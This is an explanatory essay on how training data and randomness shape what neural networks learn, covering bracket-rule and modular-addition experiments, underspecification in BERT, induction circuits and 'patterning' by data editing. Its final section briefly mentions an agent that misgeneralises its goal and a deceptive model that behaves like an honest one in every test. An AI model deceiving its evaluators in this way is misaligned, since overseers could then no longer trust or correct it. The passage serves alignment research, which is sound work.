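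These experiments all use artificial data with a known source. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested ordinary language models by putting such data in the prompt. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden processes, 30 of them designed for the study. Linear regression recovered the belief states from the models' activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. Changing the relevant part of the activations changed the predictions in a way consistent with the theory. The theory derives this geometry from the process that generated the prompt, but it doesn't explain how training on web text gave the models the ability to infer such a process.

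In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) put a hidden variable into the training data. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while one of eight artificial influences acted on its activations. The influences were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active one usually stayed the same but occasionally switched to a neighbour. A new model with 110 million weights, trained only on this text, partly tracked which influence was active (R² = 0.49). Most of this tracking didn't depend on the ring, since a model trained on text with random jumps between the same influences reached an R² of 0.41.

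The ring itself was easier to detect. Jerpelea averaged the new model's activations for each influence and looked for a circle among the eight averages. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a circle, the true one fitted best. The true order didn't stand out in the model trained on random jumps. The circle accounted for only 38% of the variation between the averages, so it was one structure among several.

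For ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden variables in advance, so researchers have to search for belief states without knowing what shape to expect. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a way to do this and warns of a common false alarm, in which several features that each cover part of a range can together form a triangle or similar shape even if the model isn't representing a mixture of probabilities.

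### Choosing between solutions with equal loss

Margin theory compares solutions by the size of their weights. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, compares them by how much freedom the weights have. Its main measure, the *local learning coefficient*, is based on the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small tolerance of the solution's own. The coefficient is the number of times this volume halves when the tolerance is halved, in the limit of a very small tolerance.

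In the two-weight model, the settings with a loss below the tolerance form a strip around the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. Since the loss is a square, halving the tolerance divides the width of the strip by √2, which is 2 to the power ½, so the coefficient is ½. If the data also included the input (1, 0) with output 1, both weights would have to be close to 1. The permitted settings would then form an ellipse whose area halves when the tolerance does, and the coefficient would be 1. A lower coefficient means that the loss constrains the weights less, and the solution is simpler in that sense.

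The coefficient matters because of how a Bayesian learner chooses between solutions. Such a learner starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates it according to how well that setting predicts n training examples. The updated probabilities are the *posterior*. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the rule for comparing the regions around two solutions, A and B. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

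log(odds of A over B) ≈ n × (loss of B − loss of A) + (coefficient of B − coefficient of A) × log n

When the losses are equal, the coefficients determine which solution is favoured, and even a modest difference in simplicity can be decisive. If B's coefficient is higher by 3 and n is 10,000, the odds in favour of A are about 10,000³, or 10¹².

But with enough data, a small difference in loss can outweigh it. Suppose B's loss is lower by 0.003 per example. With 1,000 examples, the rule still favours A by about 50 million to 1. With 10,000, it favours B by about 11 to 1, because the loss term grows in proportion to n and the other term only in proportion to log n. A Bayesian learner may therefore switch from a simple solution to a more accurate one as the dataset grows.

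In practice, networks learn by gradient descent, which follows one path through the weights, and nobody has proved that it ends up in the regions the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". They cite some theoretical and experimental support for it and regard their own training experiments as further evidence.

The correspondence could fail in at least two ways. The solutions (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5) have the same loss and the same coefficient, so the rule ranks them equally, but the starting weights determine which one training reaches. In a larger network, training could also settle in a region with very low posterior odds if every path out passed through weights with a high loss.

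The rule is also limited in practice because researchers estimate the coefficient by starting from a particular solution and nudging its weights at random. They can use the rule to compare two algorithms that somebody has already found or constructed, but not to list the algorithms that training might produce.

### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues see results like these as the beginning of a theory they call *learning mechanics*. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour and personality to psychology. They attribute the difficulty to the complexity of training. Like Stein and Raidl, they don't think information is missing, and they note that few sciences can measure their subject so completely.

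They also hope that theory will test common assumptions in interpretability research, such as that features correspond to directions, that a circuit occupies a small part of the network, and that only a few features matter for any one input. Shai and colleagues' work on separate processes is a step toward such tests, since it shows conditions under which training divides a representation into parts.

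The theory is still fragmentary. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each solvable nonlinear model describes only part of what networks do, and that no common framework connects these models. Many researchers think that training favours simple functions, but they have made this precise only in very specific settings, and they don't agree on how to measure simplicity. Candidates include the size of the weights, the size of the circuit, and the length of the shortest program that computes the same function.

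Critics think the paper makes a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be useful. Much of the work explains effects that experimenters had already found, as the margin theorem did. The best practical result is the method for tuning a wide network's step size on a narrow network, and critics note that engineers could have found it by experiment or with a much simpler model. They also object that a theory of averages won't show which algorithm a particular network has learned. The work is also very far from covering frontier models. The margin theorem covers one hidden layer and one arithmetic task, while a frontier model has many layers and learns thousands of tasks from trillions of tokens.

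Simon and colleagues agree that explaining large language models from first principles will take a long time. They expect theories of individual parts of training to be useful sooner, and argue that identifying the right basic objects can help an applied science long before a complete theory exists, as the discovery of atoms did. This seems reasonable for engineering, but a theory of averages is less helpful for predicting how a particular model will behave on an unfamiliar input, because that can depend on details the theory leaves out.

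Some critics conclude that the missing theory is mostly about data, since sophisticated theories of the training process have explained so little about frontier models. Simon and colleagues think theories of both data and training are necessary. They suggest that networks may learn mainly from a small set of dataset statistics, as deep linear networks do from the strengths of the dataset's patterns. No one yet knows what those statistics are for ordinary text.

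## Different algorithms from the same data and loss

When a programmer compiles the same source code twice, the two programs do the same thing. Training has an implicit bias towards some solutions, but runs that differ only in their random seed can still produce networks that behave differently.

### Two rules for sequences of brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label sequences of up to 40 round brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training labels perfectly. Both use a running count that starts at zero, rises by 1 at each opening bracket and falls by 1 at each closing bracket.

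- *Equal-Count*: a sequence is true if the count ends at zero, so that it has as many opening as closing brackets.
- *Nested*: a sequence is true if the count ends at zero and never falls below zero, so that every closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to match.

| Sequence | Running count | Equal-Count | Nested | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Training |
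| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | False | False | Training |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | True | False | Held-out test only |

Half of the 200,000 training sequences are true under both rules and half are false under both, so both rules give the same training loss. The researchers kept sequences like `))((` for a separate test. A network that follows Equal-Count accepts all of these, and one that follows Nested rejects them.

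The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay (including none). Li and colleagues trained 15 networks for each of the 18 combinations, using five sets of starting weights and three orders of the data. All 270 got at least 99% of new sequences right when the sequences were of the kinds seen in training, but they disagreed widely on 1,000 held-out sequences. Each row below covers 90 networks.

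| Layers | Accepted all (Equal-Count) | Rejected at least 90% (close to Nested) | Went by the first bracket | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0 | 18 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 75 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 0 | 72 |

The rule a network learned depended heavily on its number of layers. One-layer networks never learned Nested, two-layer networks tended to learn it, and three-layer networks varied widely. The number of heads made no significant difference. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards Equal-Count but two-layer networks towards Nested, so it doesn't always favour the rule a person would consider simpler. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Every LSTM that learned the task rejected more than 60% of the held-out sequences, and none learned Equal-Count.

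The 18 networks that went by the first bracket accepted a held-out sequence if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on familiar sequences, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. Many other one-layer networks seemed to pass through a similar phase during training, so Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit left over from that phase produces the behavior, and that the networks learned to override it on familiar sequences but not on others. On this account, weight decay would normally have removed the circuit.

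Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, could also shift a network's rejection rate on held-out sequences by more than 90 percentage points. These two sources of randomness had about equally large effects. Before Wang and Murfet added training examples to change which rule networks followed, they trained 100 networks on the original data with ten seeds and ten data orders. Most of these networks followed Equal-Count and some followed Nested. On average, they rejected 31% of the held-out sequences, but few individual networks were close to that average.

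Li and colleagues conclude that networks follow one rule or another rather than something in between. Their counts support this better for one-layer networks than for deeper ones. They count a network as settled only if it stays below 20% or above 80% for the rest of training, and by that measure only 53% of the transformers settled on Equal-Count or Nested. Many of the others may apply a rule imperfectly or combine several. Either way, this training setup doesn't determine what a network does with `))((`.

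### Clock, Pizza and the meaning of "the same algorithm"

The bracket networks give different answers, so their differences are easy to detect. Networks might also reach the same answers by different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported an example in *The Clock and the Pizza*, using modular addition, this time modulo 59. They used the name "Clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which represents numbers as angles and adds the angles. Some of their own networks seemed to use a different algorithm, which they called "Pizza".

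Pizza also places the numbers around a circle, but it takes the midpoint between two of them. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 is halfway between the centre and the edge, on a line through the centre at 30°. Other pairs that add up to 2, such as 1 and 1 or 11 and 3, have midpoints on the same line. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to, or equivalently which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. The two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

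Clock: cos(angle of a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos(half the angle between a and b)| × cos(angle of a + b − c)

For 9 and 5, which are 120° apart, the extra factor is 0.5. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, it is zero. Their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which is also the midpoint of 2 and 8, so it can't show whether the answer is 8 or 10. A Pizza network needs several circles with different spacings, so that one circle can distinguish sums that another can't. One such network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers left it one circle, and 91.4% when they left it three.

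Zhong and colleagues kept the task and loss the same and varied how far each network could adjust its attention, to see what determines which algorithm it learns. At one extreme, the network gave every token the same attention, and at the other it worked like an ordinary transformer. Networks with little adjustable attention mostly learned Pizza and those with a lot mostly learned Clock, with a sharp change between the two. Wider networks needed more adjustable attention before most of them learned Clock. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in a clear circle. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

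Two later papers, with several authors in common, dispute that these are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, although neither remainder alone identifies it. Similarly, each neuron responds to a group of answers close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one common to the groups on all the circles.

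Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied the neurons that come after attention, where Clock and Pizza should differ. They examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues released, and trained hundreds more. In both kinds, the neurons for a given frequency formed a flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Midpoints of pairs on a circle form a disc like this, whereas adding angles would give a circle. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible but doesn't arise naturally in training.

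This evidence is strong because it includes one of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had offered as an example of Clock. In Nanda and colleagues' account of addition, the five frequencies and the tests that removed them remain valid, but the first-layer neurons seem to add a wave for one number to a wave for the other rather than multiply the two. Some of the apparent variety among networks may therefore come from how researchers describe them. McCracken and colleagues recount a similar case, in which two teams gave incompatible accounts of networks trained under identical conditions to combine permutations.

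Whether two networks run the same algorithm also depends on how detailed the comparison is. Programmers regard two versions of a search procedure as the same algorithm even if one stores its data in a list and the other in a queue. At that level of detail, the recipe for modular addition may well determine the algorithm, but it doesn't obviously determine the frequencies. McCracken and colleagues treat these as random and prove that a few are enough. By their formula, six random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of putting the right answer ahead by more than a tenth of its score on every sum modulo 113. For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine are enough. This helps explain why Nanda and colleagues' network could rely on five of its 56 frequencies, though the largest possible margin requires all of them. Someone with only the recipe could then expect a handful of frequencies but would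 have to look at the weights to learn which ones.

### Language models that differ on unfamiliar sentences

Brackets and modular sums are artificial tasks that their designers can make as ambiguous as they like, but ordinary language data can be ambiguous too. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs all began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier added on top.

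On ordinary test sentences, the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tried sentences designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that answers yes whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first will get this wrong. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, the models scored anywhere from 0% to 66%, where guessing would score 50%. Scores were fairly consistent across models on five of the test's six main categories, and most of the variation came from the sixth, which includes the swapped pairs.

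D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that this is a general problem. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. They distinguish this from a fault in the data. In one set of skin lesion photographs, doctors had used ink to mark the lesions they thought were cancerous, and a network learned to rely on the ink. Using the ink helps any network do well on those photographs, so retraining with another seed wouldn't fix the problem. In an underspecified case, some runs learn the shortcut and others don't, but they all score about the same on the usual test.

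D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They changed details such as the random seed, which had little effect on ordinary test scores, and then tested the systems for particular weaknesses. The results of those tests varied in every area. Engineers who choose a step size or a way of setting the starting weights purely for convenience may therefore also be determining how the system behaves in use.

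Larger models may vary less. In *Generalization in NLI* (2021), three runs of RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, averaged 80% on the test McCoy and colleagues had used, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points. But three runs could easily miss an unusual one, and an average over the whole test can hide large differences between runs within a category.

The fine-tuned models also fall into groups, which is the case that Saphra used to argue for studying checkpoints. She and her co-authors describe it in full in Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They took pairs of models, including those of McCoy and colleagues, and mixed their weights in varying proportions:

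mixed weights = α × (weights of A) + (1 − α) × (weights of B)

If the loss stays low for every α between 0 and 1, the two models lie in the same basin, and if it rises, a barrier separates them. Juneja and colleagues found two clusters of models, with low loss between models in the same cluster and barriers between the clusters. Models in the smaller cluster tended to rely on which words the sentences shared, regardless of order. Those in the larger cluster used grammatical structure but also took shortcuts, such as treating any complete clause in the first sentence as implied by it. Such a model might wrongly infer from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

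A barrier alone doesn't show that two models behave differently. In the two-weight model y = abx, a = 1 and b = 2 give exactly the same outputs as a = 2 and b = 1. Halfway between them, both weights are 1.5 and their product is 2.25, so the loss on the usual two examples rises from zero to about 0.16. Juneja and colleagues needed the specially designed sentences to show that their clusters corresponded to different behaviour. They found a similar division among models trained to recognise paraphrases. With more training, models near the boundary sometimes moved to the better cluster, but those near the middle of a cluster became more firmly part of it, so longer training alone wouldn't bring all the runs into one cluster.

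### What repeated runs have in common

Many interpretability researchers hope that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits, an idea known as the *universality hypothesis*. If it were false, they might have to start again with every new network.

Some of the evidence supports the hypothesis. All 60 one-layer bracket networks trained with weight decay learned Equal-Count, whatever their seed or data order. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in every model with at least two layers. Wang and colleagues mapped four language models with different seeds, and the maps were very similar both during training and at the end.

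These results are compatible with the differences between the BERT models. The maps show how parts of a network respond to various kinds of text. All four networks had to predict the same kinds of text well, which favored separating, for instance, the beginnings of words from the ends. The BERT models diverged in how they handled swapped subjects and objects, where the training data favored correct handling much less strongly. Four runs are also too few to rule out a less common outcome. If one run in five developed a different structure, there would be about a 41% chance of not seeing it in any of four runs.

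Different heads performed the computation in those four models, so a researcher can expect to find a familiar structure in a new network but won't know where it is. This convergence still makes interpretability easier, because researchers can use what they learned from one network to search the next.

### What the source has to include

Repeating a run exactly is a separate problem from getting similar results across runs. The same seed, data, code and settings should in principle produce identical weights, but rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors divide long sums among many units and may combine the parts in a different order each time unless the software forces a fixed one. A tiny discrepancy can grow over thousands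 of training steps. An exact repeat therefore requires control over the hardware and software as well as the training recipe.

If source code must fix a network's behaviour on every input, the source has to contain the whole training recipe, including the seed, and the way the machine does its arithmetic. The first property of source code, that the same source gives the same program, then holds almost by definition. But adding the seed doesn't make the source more informative to a reader, because the seed is an arbitrary number. If seed 3 led to Equal-Count and seed 4 to Nested, nobody could tell this from the numbers 3 and 4.

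It is more useful to leave out the seed and treat the rest of the recipe as specifying a range of possible networks, some more likely than others. Some behaviors vary little across that range. Someone who knows that a bracket network has one layer and weight decay can be fairly confident that it accepts `))((`, though 60 matching runs out of 60 are still consistent with an exception rate of up to about 5%. For the recipe that Wang and Murfet ran 100 times, the best guess is Equal-Count, but that guess will be wrong for a substantial minority of networks.

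Someone who has the recipe but not the weights can narrow down which algorithm the network learned only by training. Repeating the original run exactly would reproduce the weights, but would take as much compute as the first time. Training many copies with different seeds would show how common each outcome is, but not which one occurred in the network in use. Developers can afford to train 100 small bracket classifiers but not 100 frontier language models, so the range of outcomes for frontier models is largely unknown.

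Someone with the weights can run the network on `))((`, if they think to try it. They may also find clues without testing that sequence. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, on familiar sequences, separated the positions where the running count was below zero from the rest. Among the two-layer and three-layer networks that had such a head, 96% rejected most of the held-out sequences. However, only 68% of the networks that rejected most of those sequences had such a head.

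When Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly, networks whose heads picked out the violations became worse at rejecting held-out sequences, while networks with another type of head, whose preference depended on whether the last bracket was itself a violation, became better at rejecting them. In the networks that improved, the head was a sign of the Nested rule even though it interfered with applying that rule. The researchers could recognise it as a sign only because they had trained and compared many networks.

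## Changing the training data to change the mechanism

A programmer can find out what a line of source code does by changing it and recompiling the program. Researchers can similarly study the effects of training data by editing it, training new networks and comparing what forms inside them. Many of these experiments concern the induction circuit or *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input while the weights stay fixed.

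### Data that encourage a network to use its context

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to label handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight characters with their labels, then a ninth for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize it. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the network could also copy the label from the context. Both strategies give the right answer, much as both bracket rules fit the bracket data.

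The researchers tested which strategy a network used by showing it two unfamiliar characters with randomly assigned labels, four examples of each, and having it label another example. The network could get the right label only from the context, and guessing would score 50%. They tested memory separately, with familiar characters that did not appear in the context.

Networks relied more on context and less on memory when more of the training sequences were bursty, when there were 1,600 different characters instead of 100, and when the drawings of each character varied more. The effect of variation surprised the researchers because variation makes the task harder, but it seems to have hindered memorization more than copying. Giving each character several possible labels, with one chosen for each sequence, also increased the use of context.

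When all characters were equally common, no network was good at both memorizing characters and using the context. Chan and colleagues then made each character's frequency proportional to 1/rank^α, where the most common character has rank 1. At α = 1, the most common character appears twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third. Networks trained on these data memorized the ten most common characters and still used the context for unfamiliar ones. Word frequencies in natural languages follow roughly the same pattern.

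The architecture mattered too. Recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same data, never did better than chance at using context.

Chan and colleagues measured only behaviour, using labelled images. Aoyama and colleagues looked for induction heads in language models and varied the proportion of training passages in which a pair of tokens recurs. More repetition made the heads strengthen faster but didn't significantly change when they began to form. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. In experiments with artificial languages, the main factors were how often pairs recur and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second. The frequency distribution, which had been important for combining memory with context, affected induction heads only in borderline cases.

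### Calculating which data to change

In these experiments, people guessed which property of the data might matter and then varied it. Wang and Murfet instead try to calculate what change to make to the data. They call this problem *patterning* and describe it as the reverse of interpretability, because the goal is to find data that would produce a desired structure.

Their method uses susceptibilities, which Wang and colleagues had used to map a small language model. The precise definition starts with a measure of structure. For an attention head, the measure is its slack, which is the average rise in the loss when one nudges that head's weights at random and freezes all the others. Nudges that raise the loss a lot are less likely, so a head has little slack if the data constrain it tightly. Leaving out a constant factor, the susceptibility is

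susceptibility to a token = rate of change of slack as that token becomes more common in its context

For example, training the one-weight model y = wx on (1, 2) and (2, 4) gives a loss of 2.5(w − 2)². If the nudges have a standard deviation of 0.1, the slack is 2.5 × 0.01 = 0.025. If (2, 4) makes up 60% of the data instead of half, the loss becomes 2.8(w − 2)², which constrains the weight more tightly and makes the likely nudges smaller. The slack, still measured with the original loss, falls to about 0.0223.

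The estimate that Wang and colleagues had used, which needs no retraining, is a covariance over these random nudges:

susceptibility = −covariance(rise in overall loss, loss on the token − overall loss)

In the example, a nudge that raises the overall loss raises the error on (2, 4) even more, so the covariance is positive and the susceptibility negative. The negative sign correctly indicates that more copies of (2, 4) would reduce the slack. The estimated slack is 0.022 when (2, 4) makes up 60% of the data, which is nearly right. When (2, 4) makes up all the data, the estimate is 0.010, but the true value is about 0.016. The estimate assumes that the slack changes in proportion to the shift in the data, which is accurate only for small shifts.

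A real network has many heads and many kinds of data. Their susceptibilities form a table, or matrix, called χ, and the general relation is

change in structure = χ × change in data

Here is a made-up case with two heads and three kinds of text:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Head B | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Adding 0.5 units of text 1 would raise the measure for head A by 1 without changing the measure for head B, but many other combinations would also work. The *pseudoinverse* of χ gives the one with the smallest sum of squared changes, which is about 0.42 more of text 1, 0.17 more of text 2 and 0.08 less of text 3. Some targets are impossible. For example, if both heads responded identically to every kind of text, no change in the mixture could affect only one of them.

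Wang and Murfet break the matrix into pairs to find out which changes are possible. Each pair links a pattern in the data to a pattern across the heads, so changing the pattern across the heads only requires giving more or less weight to the matching pattern in the data.

### Strengthening and suppressing the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet tested this on the 3-million-weight transformer that Wang and colleagues had mapped. The second strongest pair for this model links repeated phrases in the text to the balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the network. Wang and Murfet scored how strongly each training token fit the repetition pattern, which is the data side of this pair. They then multiplied the loss on high-scoring tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with different seeds for each setting.

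With a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed. With the normal weight of 1, models usually had one induction head and sometimes two. Weights of 2 and 4 made the heads form sooner and grow stronger, and models with a weight of 4 often had three. The previous-token heads that supply the first stage of the circuit changed similarly.

As a side effect of the edit, models with a weight of 0 responded differently to numbers and parts of words. On ordinary text, the models with unaltered weights had the lowest loss, so strengthening the circuit made the model slightly worse overall.

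The experiment confirms that repeated phrases drive the circuit's formation, but it is weaker evidence that controlling the circuit requires susceptibilities. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with a simple rule in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a model with a billion weights and ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair of tokens seen earlier in the text. These tokens made up 31.7% of the total. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever scored above 80% on a test for induction, compared with 12 in an ordinary model.

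After 5,000 training steps, the altered model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 13.3% of the time, while the ordinary model did so 93.7% of the time. A third model, for which the researchers ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens, scored 93.5%. The drop therefore came from which tokens they ignored, not how many.

Applying that rule takes very little computation, whereas calculating the susceptibilities for Wang and Murfet's induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. The calculation would be more useful for a structure whose data nobody can describe with a simple rule, but Wang and Murfet haven't yet shown such a case in a language model. They expect the ratio to fall for larger models, and suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities.

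The researchers also edited data by hand to change the "spacing fin", the part of the map where spaces are arranged by how many spaces precede them. When they replaced every run of spaces with a single space, the fin lost its shape. They then guessed that long runs of another symbol would create a similar structure, and turned about half of the closing curly brackets in the data into runs of up to 50. A new fin formed, arranged by the number of preceding brackets. This is better evidence of control than removing the old fin, because the researchers had predicted a structure that the original model lacked.

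### How much data an edit has to change

Removing only the most influential examples has a smaller effect. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* estimates how strongly each training sample affected particular heads in models with 14 million to 160 million weights. Deleting the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Deleting or repeating random samples made little difference. But the heads in the edited models eventually became about equally strong.

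In another run, the researchers ignored 95% of the samples during the period when the heads normally form, and the heads still strengthened. Repetition is so common in text that the remaining samples were enough. Wang and Murfet's weight of 0 had a much larger effect, probably because it removed strong repetition from all the training data, while deleting influential samples left plenty in the rest.

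Many of the most influential samples would look like rubbish to a person cleaning a dataset. They included fragments of XML and LaTeX, database entries, and a string that repeats "Aczg". The researchers had a language model write programs that generate text with similar patterns. Adding this text had raised induction scores by 10–16% by the time they stopped adding it. Patterns found with the 14-million-weight model raised the score of the 160-million-weight model by 9.8%, while patterns found with the larger model raised it by only 2.6%. Researchers may therefore be able to design some edits with less compute by using a small model, at least over this range of sizes.

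### A stronger circuit does not always change behaviour

The experiments in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* also changed how well models used earlier text, as measured by Olsson and colleagues' score. The score improved when induction heads formed sooner and worsened when they formed later. The paper presents this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but acknowledges that a hidden common cause is possible.

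But Şahin and colleagues found that this measure mostly reflects copying. When they calculated a similar score using only tokens that simple copying couldn't predict, their altered model did about as well as the ordinary one. They also gave both models 34 tasks whose answers don't have to appear in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital after seeing a few other countries paired with their capitals.

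| Prompts | Ordinary model | Model with copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| As usual | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Correct answer never appears among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The ordinary model got some of its usual score by copying answers that happened to be in the prompt. Suppressing copying therefore left the other kind of in-context learning intact, and may have helped it. The main results come from one seed per condition, but two more seeds and a model with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

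Strengthening the circuit doesn't reliably help either. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed artificial sequences into ordinary training text, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. In models with 130 million to 1 billion weights, this increased the activity of induction heads but didn't consistently improve performance on tasks with a few worked examples. At the largest size, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple tasks, such as choosing or capitalizing words.

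Sabry and Belz then removed the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores. Performance fell most, in relative terms, in the models trained only on natural text, so the extra induction activity in the other models seems to have been partly redundant. They also trained models on sequences whose second half repeated the first half backwards. Almost no heads for backward copying formed, although such heads would have helped predict the second half. Editing the data can therefore fail to produce the intended mechanism, or can produce one the network doesn't depend on much.

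### Choosing between two bracket rules

Wang and Murfet addressed behaviour more directly with the bracket task, in which the Nested and Equal-Count rules fit the training data equally well. They wanted to change which rule networks learned without adding any of the held-out sequences that distinguish the two. Someone who already knew the right answer for `))((` could add labelled examples like it, as Karpathy recommended for debugging. Wang and Murfet's method is meant for cases where that isn't possible.

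They measured the susceptibilities of 30 of Li and colleagues' networks to 1,024 training sequences. Their measure of structure here was the local learning coefficient, which is lower when the loss constrains the weights less. For each sequence, they compared the three networks closest to Nested with the three closest to Equal-Count. If adding a sequence would raise one solution's coefficient more than the other's, a Bayesian learner should shift towards the solution whose coefficient rises less.

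Two kinds of sequence stood out, both of which are false under either rule.

| Kind | Example | Running count | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nested | `(())))` | 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | A correctly nested sequence with two extra closing brackets at the end |
| Almost equal | `))((((` | −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | Two too many brackets of one kind, with at least as much of the path below zero as above it |

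The researchers generated more sequences of each kind and used them to replace some of the other false examples. They then trained 100 networks on each dataset. A network that follows Nested perfectly scores 1 on the held-out sequences, and one that follows Equal-Count scores 0.

| Training data | Mean score on held-out sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested examples | 0.004 |
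| More almost-equal examples | 0.497 |

All 100 networks trained with the almost-nested sequences learned Equal-Count. This is surprising, because a teacher might add such near misses to make students pay attention to nesting. Equal-Count labels the added sequences correctly too, so they don't count against it. Instead, they constrain the weights of a Nested network more tightly. This may be because such a network has to detect a violation that comes only at the end, though Wang and Murfet don't establish the reason.

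The susceptibilities predicted that these examples would raise the coefficient of Nested and leave that of Equal-Count almost unchanged, and measurements on 15 existing networks confirmed this. Even a small rise can have a large effect. By the rule for Bayesian learners, if Nested's coefficient rises by 1 on a dataset of 200,000 examples and the losses stay equal, the odds in favour of Equal-Count grow 200,000-fold. The result was a success for the theory, because most people would probably have predicted it wrongly.

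Wang and Murfet chose the almost-equal examples to move networks towards Nested by raising the coefficient of Equal-Count. Instead, the coefficient fell for both solutions. The networks still moved towards Nested because its coefficient fell much further, making it relatively simpler. Wang and Murfet suggest that the edit was too large for the linear approximation, as in the one-weight example where (2, 4) makes up all the data.

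The almost-equal examples also had a smaller effect, although the researchers added more of them. One likely reason is that such sequences were already common. Among 100,000 random sequences, about 3,700 were almost-equal and only about 500 were almost-nested.

Getting both directions right is encouraging, but with only two edits, guessing would do the same a quarter of the time. There was also no comparison dataset in which the same number of false examples were replaced by another kind, chosen without using susceptibilities. That comparison would show how much of the shift came from the calculation and how much from changing the data at all.

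The method also requires networks that have already learned each solution, and researchers have to know which network learned which solution. For brackets, they could sort the networks by their answers on the held-out sequences. Patterning is therefore more like choosing between existing programs than writing a new one. Similarly, in the induction experiment, researchers had to recognise the induction circuit before they could target it.

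### The argument for studying data as a route to alignment

A year before the patterning experiments, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argued in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that AI alignment requires this kind of knowledge. They define alignment as ensuring that an AI system tries to do what a human wants. They observe that most alignment methods work by changing the data. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of good behaviour, or reward it according to people's preferences between its answers. These methods influence the network's internal structure only indirectly, yet that structure determines what the network does in unfamiliar situations.

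Good data may not be enough even if aligned behaviour is the unique best solution. Human values are complicated, with many exceptions, so a Bayesian learner with limited data might prefer a simple rule that agrees with them in most training examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that gradient descent can behave similarly, citing an experiment in which small transformers first approached a simpler, general solution and then moved to a more complex, memorized one.

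They conclude that researchers need to learn both to "read" structure in networks and to "write" it through data, and they call the second skill patterning. Wang and Murfet later suggested how this might help with an agent that learned to go to a corner because the cheese it was supposed to find was usually there. Researchers could look for training examples that raise the complexity of "go to the corner" more than that of "go to the cheese", and add more of them. Nobody has yet tried this on an advanced model. It would be much harder there to obtain an example of each solution and tell them apart, since a deceptive model might behave exactly like an honest one in every available test.

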